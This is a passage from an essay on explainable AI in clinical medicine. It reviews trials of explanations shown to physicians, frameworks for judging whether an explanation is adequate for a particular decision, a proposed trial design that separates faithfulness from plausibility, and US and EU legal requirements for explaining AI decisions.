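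Some studies can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice it accompanies. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 physicians predicted whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% after they saw a model's predictions together with SHAP explanations, but the predictions alone might have raised accuracy as much. Trials of the dermatologist-like system for melanoma compared explained advice with plain advice, but clinicians always saw the explained version second.

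Wrong advice also tends to appear only on particular cases. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026), participants looked for fluid around the lungs on 24 films. The advice was always correct on 18 films and always incorrect on the other six. If participants did worse on those six, either the bad advice or the difficulty of the films might be the reason. Giving half of the participants correct advice on each film and the other half incorrect advice would separate the two effects.

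In nearly all of these experiments, participants also judge images or written cases on a screen. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or wait an hour, any of which might expose a wrong recommendation. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024) describes a more realistic experiment in which intensive care physicians examined a mannequin, reviewed the patient's data and chose doses of fluid and blood pressure drugs for sepsis. Some of the AI recommendations were safe and others were unsafe.

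The largest gap in the evidence is whether faithfulness itself affects clinicians' decisions. Xu and colleagues compared text unconnected to the model's workings with heatmaps that had some connection to them. But the text also differed from the heatmaps in form, clinical content and how convincing people found it, so any of these differences could explain the results. Jabbour and colleagues' heatmaps seem to have shown the biased models' faults correctly, but no group in the trial saw false heatmaps of the same models.

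A study of insulin doses, *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026), came closer. In ten cases, the researchers kept the model's recommended dose but altered its explanation by shuffling which patient factors went with which contributions to the dose, without telling the clinicians. Few trials change the explanation while leaving the advice alone. However, experts also checked that the shuffled explanations did not happen to describe a plausible, if rare, patient. The explanations were therefore both unfaithful and implausible, and a clinician who distrusted them might have been reacting only to the implausibility.

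A trial that gives each doctor a dozen images is unlikely to detect whether faithful explanations affect decisions differently from equally plausible unfaithful ones. Two doctors who see the same X-ray and read the same sentence about a pleural line have no reason to decide differently, even if one doctor's model used the line and the other's used a chest drain. Faithfulness can affect their decisions only over many patients, as each doctor comes to expect the model to succeed or fail in certain cases.

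## What would show that an explanation is adequate for a decision

An explanation is adequate for a decision if there is evidence that it lets a given person make that decision well. The same explanation can therefore be adequate for one decision and useless for another. If a hospital learns that a model's score was "raised because of the chest drain", it knows not to rely on the model in its emergency department, but a patient who reads this learns nothing about whether to accept treatment. Whether an explanation must also match how the model works depends on the decision.

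### Adequate for whom, and for what

In *Explanatory pragmatism*, Nyrup and Robinson (2022) base a definition of explainability on this idea. They regard an explanation as something one person tells another to help them understand, and understanding as the ability to draw useful conclusions. Someone who has memorised a textbook on computers but can't work out why a computer has stopped working doesn't understand computers. How much a person needs to understand depends on their purpose. In Nyrup and Robinson's example, Mo understands his fridge well enough to keep food fresh, but when it breaks he needs Jill, who can repair it.

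On this definition, a model is explainable to an audience to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the conclusions the purpose requires. Whoever assesses the explanation sets the purpose, and they need not be part of the audience. A regulator can therefore insist that doctors be able to recognise a model's mistakes, even if the doctors asked only for reassurance.

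More information doesn't always make an explanation adequate for a decision. Nyrup and Robinson describe a hospital where two specially trained nurses monitored a model that warned of sepsis and translated its warnings into actions for other staff. The doctors wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They didn't ask what had caused a patient's sepsis, because the cause wouldn't change the treatment.

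Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, also hold that adequacy depends on who needs the explanation. They propose that explanations should help doctors intervene, and that developers should test whether the trust these explanations produce is deserved. They therefore prefer counterfactual images to heatmaps. A counterfactual image is a copy of the patient's film altered just enough to change the model's label, so it shows what kind of change affects the label as well as where.

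This is an advantage, but their first principle, as stated, requires explanations to identify changes that would help the patient. A counterfactual image shows what would change the model's output. For example, painting out a pleural line lowers the model's score but doesn't re-expand the lung. The user study they cite in favour of such images recruited people who were not medical experts, so it is weak evidence about doctors.

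### The objection that anything can pass

If the purpose of an explanation sets the standard for judging it, almost any explanation seems adequate when the purpose is undemanding. Nyrup and Robinson discuss an extreme case in which a model predicts that a patient will not recover from a coma, and the relatives ask why. If the relatives believe in astrology, and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, then an account of the positions of the stars would be a good explanation.

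Nyrup and Robinson accept this conclusion but do not think it is a serious problem. In almost any real conversation, the relatives would also want the story to be true, and the astrological one is not. If a hospital said it was aiming only for coherence, critics could object to that aim, since medical ethics normally requires honesty. Each purpose sets a standard that an explanation can fail. Similarly, a height of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but anyone with a tape measure can check whether a person counts as tall once they know which standard applies.

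The reply works only if somebody states the purpose before the test. Suppose a company sells a heatmap as a way to catch a model's errors, and a trial finds that doctors who see it catch no more errors than before but enjoy using the system more. The company can then say that the heatmap was meant to make doctors comfortable with AI, and that it succeeded. A hospital can prevent this by writing down in advance who will use the explanation, which decision depends on it and what result would count as failure.

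In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, a revision of the framework, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) say that the quality of an explanation depends on people's goals, tools and circumstances as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. How much faithfulness matters therefore has to be judged separately for each decision.

### Five decisions

| Decision | Who takes it | Match needed | Evidence of adequacy |
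|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or override one output | Treating doctor | None for facts about the patient; dependence for claims about the model | Doctors accept more right outputs and override more wrong ones |
| Discuss a treatment | Doctor and patient | None for the clinical reasons; dependence if the model's advice counts as a reason | The reasons agree with the record and with research, and the patient can say how the options differ |
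| Adopt a model at a new hospital | Managers and senior doctors | Dependence | The explanation predicts which local patients the model will fail |
| Look for bias or shortcuts | Developer or auditor | Dependence; match with the mechanism may reveal faults nobody suspects | Auditors find planted faults and clear sound models |
| Investigate a harm | Investigator or court | Dependence in the individual case; match with the mechanism for some repairs | Changing the suspected factor changes the output that did the harm |

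A doctor deciding whether to accept a model's output needs to know whether it is likely to be wrong for this patient. The text in Xu and colleagues' dermatology trial did not describe how the diagnostic model worked. If another trial showed that such text improved physicians' decisions, the text would be adequate for those decisions even if it did not match how the model worked. The screen should then present the text as information about the patient and leave out the word "because".

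Doctors also have to combine the output with other evidence, and to do that they need to know something about the model. Nyrup and Robinson imagine a blood test for an enzyme linked to recovery from a coma. If the enzyme comes from the same brain activity that a model already measures, a doctor who counts both results is partly counting the same evidence twice.

A false statement about what a model responded to could change a patient's treatment, even if the doctor reads the X-ray correctly. Suppose the odds that a patient has a pneumothorax are 1 to 10 before anyone sees the X-ray. The doctor finds what looks like a pleural line, which multiplies the odds by 9 and brings the probability to 47%. The model also flags the X-ray. If the flag is independent of the line, it multiplies the odds by a further 5, and the probability rises to 82%. But if the model responded only to that same line,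 the flag adds little, and the probability stays closer to 47%.

A doctor who disagrees with a black box can often resolve the conflict by examining the patient again or ordering a CT scan, although Blackman and Veerapen quote the worry that reason can't resolve it. In such a disagreement, an explanation is most useful when there is no time for another test or no test would settle the question.

A patient discussing treatment mainly needs clinical reasons that fit their own values, but may also ask what would happen if something changed. *Explainable AI in healthcare* argues that explanation methods are good at describing models but often can't supply the causal information that many people want. Suppose a model predicts that a patient has a high risk of stroke, partly because of their weight, and the patient asks whether losing weight would help. The doctor can enter a lower weight and see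 the predicted risk fall, but only studies of people who lost weight can show whether the patient's actual risk would fall too. To test whether an explanation is adequate for this conversation, researchers could ask patients afterwards how the options differ and what each would probably do for them.

Nyrup and Robinson discuss the decision to adopt a model elsewhere, using the example of a system from a military hospital in Beijing. It predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness after a brain injury will recover within 12 months. The model is a linear formula with nine inputs, drawn from brain scans and facts such as the patient's age. It was 88% accurate on new patients, including some in Guangzhou. It also correctly predicted the recovery of seven of eight patients whom doctors had scored so low that their families could legally have withdrawn life support.

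Anyone can read the model's formula, so an explanation can match the mechanism completely, but a doctor in another city still can't tell from that explanation whether the model will work there. One of the model's most important inputs is activity in the default mode network, a set of brain areas most active when a person is at rest. Antidepressants, inflammation, childhood poverty and Alzheimer's disease can all affect this activity. Nobody knows enough about the brain to say whether they would make the predictions for unconscious patients less accurate, so a hospital where these factors are more common might get worse results. Nyrup and Robinson make the same point with an imaginary traffic model that predicts jams at one junction from activity in a car park across the city. Its users can see which input matters, but unless they know why, they can't say whether the prediction will still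 hold after the roads change.

Nyrup and Robinson assume that the doctor can't test the model locally first. A hospital that can test it should, and an explanation can help it decide which patients to include in the test. For the Beijing model, that would mean including patients who had been taking antidepressants. For this purpose, the explanation only needs to cite factors that the model depends on. The hospital could write down which patients the explanation implies the model will fail on, then compare that prediction with the results.

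An auditor looking for bias or shortcuts gains nothing from an explanation's plausibility, because a plausible explanation lets a shortcut go unnoticed. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* warns radiologists against choosing the method that fits their clinical intuition when explanation methods disagree, since that would defeat the purpose of an audit. An auditor can instead test whether the model's output depends on a particular feature, but must first suspect that feature. The test can also miss bias, since deleting a patient's recorded ethnicity may not change the output if the model can infer ethnicity from other inputs. Examining the model's mechanism may reveal features that nobody had thought to test.

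Researchers can test whether an explanation is adequate for an audit by planting shortcuts in some models and asking auditors to find them. They should count false alarms as well as successes. If 10 of 100 models have a shortcut, auditors who flag 80% of the faulty models and 20% of the sound ones will flag 26 models, of which 18 are sound.

Finally, suppose the drain detector gives a low score to an untreated pneumothorax, an emergency doctor sends the patient home, and the patient dies. An investigator has to find out why the score was low and why the doctor accepted it. To answer the first question, engineers can run the same version of the model on the same film, add a drain to the image and see whether the score rises. They may have to look inside the network to repair the fault, or to check whether a repair has removed it. (If a language model gave the advice, they would need to run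 it many times, because its answers vary.)

The second question is about the explanation on the screen that night, whether true or false. If the doctor read "no pleural line detected", those words may have contributed to the death. The hospital therefore needs to keep the explanation, along with the film and the version of the model, because an explanation generated later might be different. Blackman and Veerapen quote some writers who think doctors need explanations to defend their decisions, and others who think a model's accuracy is justification enough. An accuracy figure could show that it was reasonable to use the model in general, but not that it was reasonable to follow it for a patient with a visible pleural line.

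### Why accuracy can hide a harm

Trials usually study the first of these decisions, and their main result is often the share of cases that doctors got right. That share can mislead. In an invented example, an AI system answers a yes-or-no question about each of 1,000 patients and is right about 900 of them. Because the question has only two answers, a doctor who overrides the system corrects its answer if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right.

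| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Discriminating explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 70% | 40% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 835 | 895 | 895 |
| Needless overrides | 135 | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 30 | 60 | 15 |
| Total cost | 285 | 345 | 165 |

The persuasive explanation makes doctors agree with the system more often, whether it is right or wrong, while the discriminating one helps them tell when it is wrong. Doctors make 895 correct decisions with either explanation, so in a trial that reported only accuracy, the two would appear equally good and both would appear better than no explanation.

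The last row assumes that following a wrong output does five times as much harm as a needless override:

cost = needless overrides + w × wrong outputs followed, with w = 5

By this measure, the persuasive explanation is worse than none because it doubles the number of wrong outputs that doctors follow. It would be better than no explanation only if w were below 3, and better than the discriminating explanation only if w were below 1. A doctor who accepted every output would make 900 correct decisions, more than a doctor given either explanation, but would incur a penalty of 500.

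A hospital should choose w before it sees the results, and may need more than one value. Following the model when it misses a pneumothorax can be fatal, whereas following a false alarm may lead only to a second X-ray.

### A framework for testing explanations

Developers seldom measure the quality of explanations at all. Of 490 radiology studies in one systematic review, 179 used some method of explanation, but according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* only one formally measured how good the explanations were. The 2025 framework by Lago and colleagues, the scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), is an attempt to change this. It has four criteria:

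- consistency, or whether similar inputs receive similar explanations
- plausibility, or how closely the explanation agrees with the known answer
- fidelity, their word for faithfulness
- usefulness, or whether the explanation helps doctors to do the task better or faster

Lago and colleagues propose that developers report the results on a card, together with the intended audience, the task and the cases in which the method is known to fail. They tested two heatmap methods against the first three criteria, using 150 simulated mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. When they lowered the simulated X-ray dose or rotated the image, the heatmaps changed noticeably although the model's accuracy held steady. One method, Ablation CAM, switches off parts of the network in turn and records the effect on the output. Its heatmaps were more plausible and more faithful than those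 of the other method, Eigen CAM, which displays the dominant patterns in the network's activity. No doctors took part, so the study did not measure usefulness.

One of their illustrations of fidelity is questionable. They removed the most highlighted area of an image and ran the model again. The heatmap changed greatly, which they take as a sign of high fidelity, but the model's prediction stayed the same. This shows that the heatmap depended on the highlighted area, but gives no evidence that the prediction did.

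The criteria are also applied in a fixed order. A method must pass the tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity, in that order, before doctors try it, because trials with doctors are expensive. Since plausibility comes before fidelity, a heatmap that correctly highlighted the chest drain could be rejected as implausible before anyone discovered that it was right. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a heatmap that is faithful to a flawed model because it highlights patient information in the background of the image. Such a heatmap is the most valuable kind for an auditor. It would be safer to measure fidelity first and treat an implausible but faithful explanation as a reason to investigate the model.

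Consistency can mislead too, since a heatmap that looked the same for every patient would be perfectly consistent. Lago and colleagues set no passing thresholds and say each application needs its own. This fits Nyrup and Robinson's view. Whether a heatmap appears on a doctor's screen should depend on its usefulness, while an auditor should care far more about fidelity.

### A trial that separates faithfulness from plausibility

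None of this shows whether faithfulness improves doctors' decisions. To find out, researchers would have to vary faithfulness and plausibility separately. They could do so with two explanations for a flag and two models, one that responds only to pleural lines and one that responds only to chest drains.

| | "Flagged because of a pleural line" | "Flagged because of a chest drain" |
|---|---|---|
| Line detector | Faithful, plausible | Unfaithful, implausible |
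| Drain detector | Unfaithful, plausible | Faithful, implausible |

Researchers would randomly assign each doctor to one of the four combinations. In the first stage, every film would show both a line and a drain or neither, so the two models would give identical outputs. All four groups would see the same films and flags, and only the explanations would differ. Two more groups would see one model's outputs without explanations.

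Doctors would then read new films that show either a drain or what looks like a pleural line, but not both. They would see the model's output without an explanation, so any difference between the groups would have to come from what they had learned to expect. A quarter of the films would show an untreated pneumothorax, which the drain detector misses. Another quarter would show a re-expanded lung with the drain still in place, where the drain detector raises a false alarm. The other half would show healthy lungs with a skin fold that the line detector mistakes for a pleural line. Each model would therefore be wrong on half of the films.

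Let LD be the share of wrong outputs overridden by doctors who used the line detector and read about drains, and name the other groups in the same way. Then

effect of faithfulness = ½ [(LL − LD) + (DD − DL)]

effect of plausibility = ½ [(LL − LD) + (DL − DD)]

The first formula counts each explanation once as faithful and once as unfaithful, so a general tendency to trust one explanation more than another cancels out. The researchers would make the same calculation for correct outputs that were accepted.

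If doctors shown faithful explanations overrode more of a model's wrong outputs than doctors shown unfaithful ones, and accepted as many right outputs, this would be direct evidence that faithfulness protects patients. Hospitals would then have good grounds to require that every explanation they display be tested for whether the model's output depends on the factors it cites. If plausible explanations instead led doctors to accept more outputs, right and wrong alike, and faithfulness made no difference, doctors would be trusting the model more without getting better at spotting its errors. Hospitals should then not show these explanations to doctors, though their auditors might still need them.

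A benefit might also appear only among doctors who used the drain detector and had read about drains. The explanation would then have served as a warning about a bad model, and it would be more sensible to withdraw the model than to make every doctor compensate for it. Finally, both groups that read about pleural lines might do equally well, and better than doctors without explanations. That would support the view that good clinical reasons are enough for this decision, perhaps because reading them prompts doctors to look at the edge of the lung.

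A small trial that found no difference would mean little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in overrides from 60% to 70%, researchers would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group. If each doctor reads 20 films in the second stage and the AI is wrong on ten of them, that requires about 35 doctors per group. In practice it would take more, because answers from the same doctor tend to be similar.

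### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have not adopted anything like the three grades of faithfulness, and they mostly do not specify what makes an explanation good. *The Right to Explanation in AI* therefore turns to policy documents, including four principles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One principle is that an explanation should accurately describe how the system reached its conclusion. This calls for faithfulness, but the principles are not law. The binding rules differ on what must be explained.

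| Rule | What people must be able to learn | Closest to |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption for decision support | The basis of a recommendation | Justification |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | How to interpret and use the output | Adequacy for the user's task |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | When to doubt or override the system | Adequacy for the user's task |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Justification |
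| EU Court of Justice, C-203/22 | How personal data led to the result | Dependence on cited factors |

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis of the software's recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. The FDA's guidance on this exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends a plain-language account of the software's methods, data and test results. A doctor can often review a recommendation by comparing it with the patient's record and a published guideline, without knowing how the software works inside. This condition is therefore closest to a requirement for justification. On a natural reading, though, it excludes some rationalisations. If one language model makes a recommendation and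 another invents reasons for it, the doctor can only review reasons that were not the basis of the recommendation.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* points out that the exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, however well its output is explained. Radiology accounts for 77% of the AI devices the FDA has cleared, according to *Closing the trust gap in medical imaging AI*, so the test has little relevance to heatmaps. In 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding transparency principles for machine learning devices. Under these principles, developers should tell users about a device's purpose, performance and limitations.

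The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 13 requires enough transparency for hospitals and other users to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking the case oneself. Neither article prescribes a method of explanation or how closely an explanation must match the model. A persuasive explanation that led doctors to follow wrong outputs more often would undermine the oversight Article 14 requires, even if it accurately described how the model works.

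Under the amended *Article 113*, these two articles will not apply until 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by name, such as emergency triage, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain in the second group, although machinery is no longer in it.

The duties may also shrink before then. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made these changes, allows the European Commission to avoid duplicated work by limiting particular requirements where product-safety law already protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the limits, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and they could affect both Article 13 and Article 14. Manufacturers therefore don't yet know exactly what they will have to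 explain in 2028.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Such an explanation is closer to a justification of the decision than a description of the model, but its account of the AI's role must be true. The right covers uses the Act lists by name, so it excludes systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, and *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, from Eduverse, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions. But the rules that class systems as high-risk start only in December 2027, so it is doubtful that any patient can use the right before then.

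In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice came closest to requiring that an explanation match the model. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that they are entitled to learn the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, so a plausible reason that played no part in the decision is not enough. A complex formula or a description of every step is also inadequate, because the customer couldn't understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which shows how the result depends on the cited factors.

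The ruling concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so it will rarely apply when a doctor weighs a model's output before deciding. It could apply if a hospital let an algorithm rank patients for treatment on its own. If badminton had moved Hal down the list, he could then insist that the hospital tell him so.
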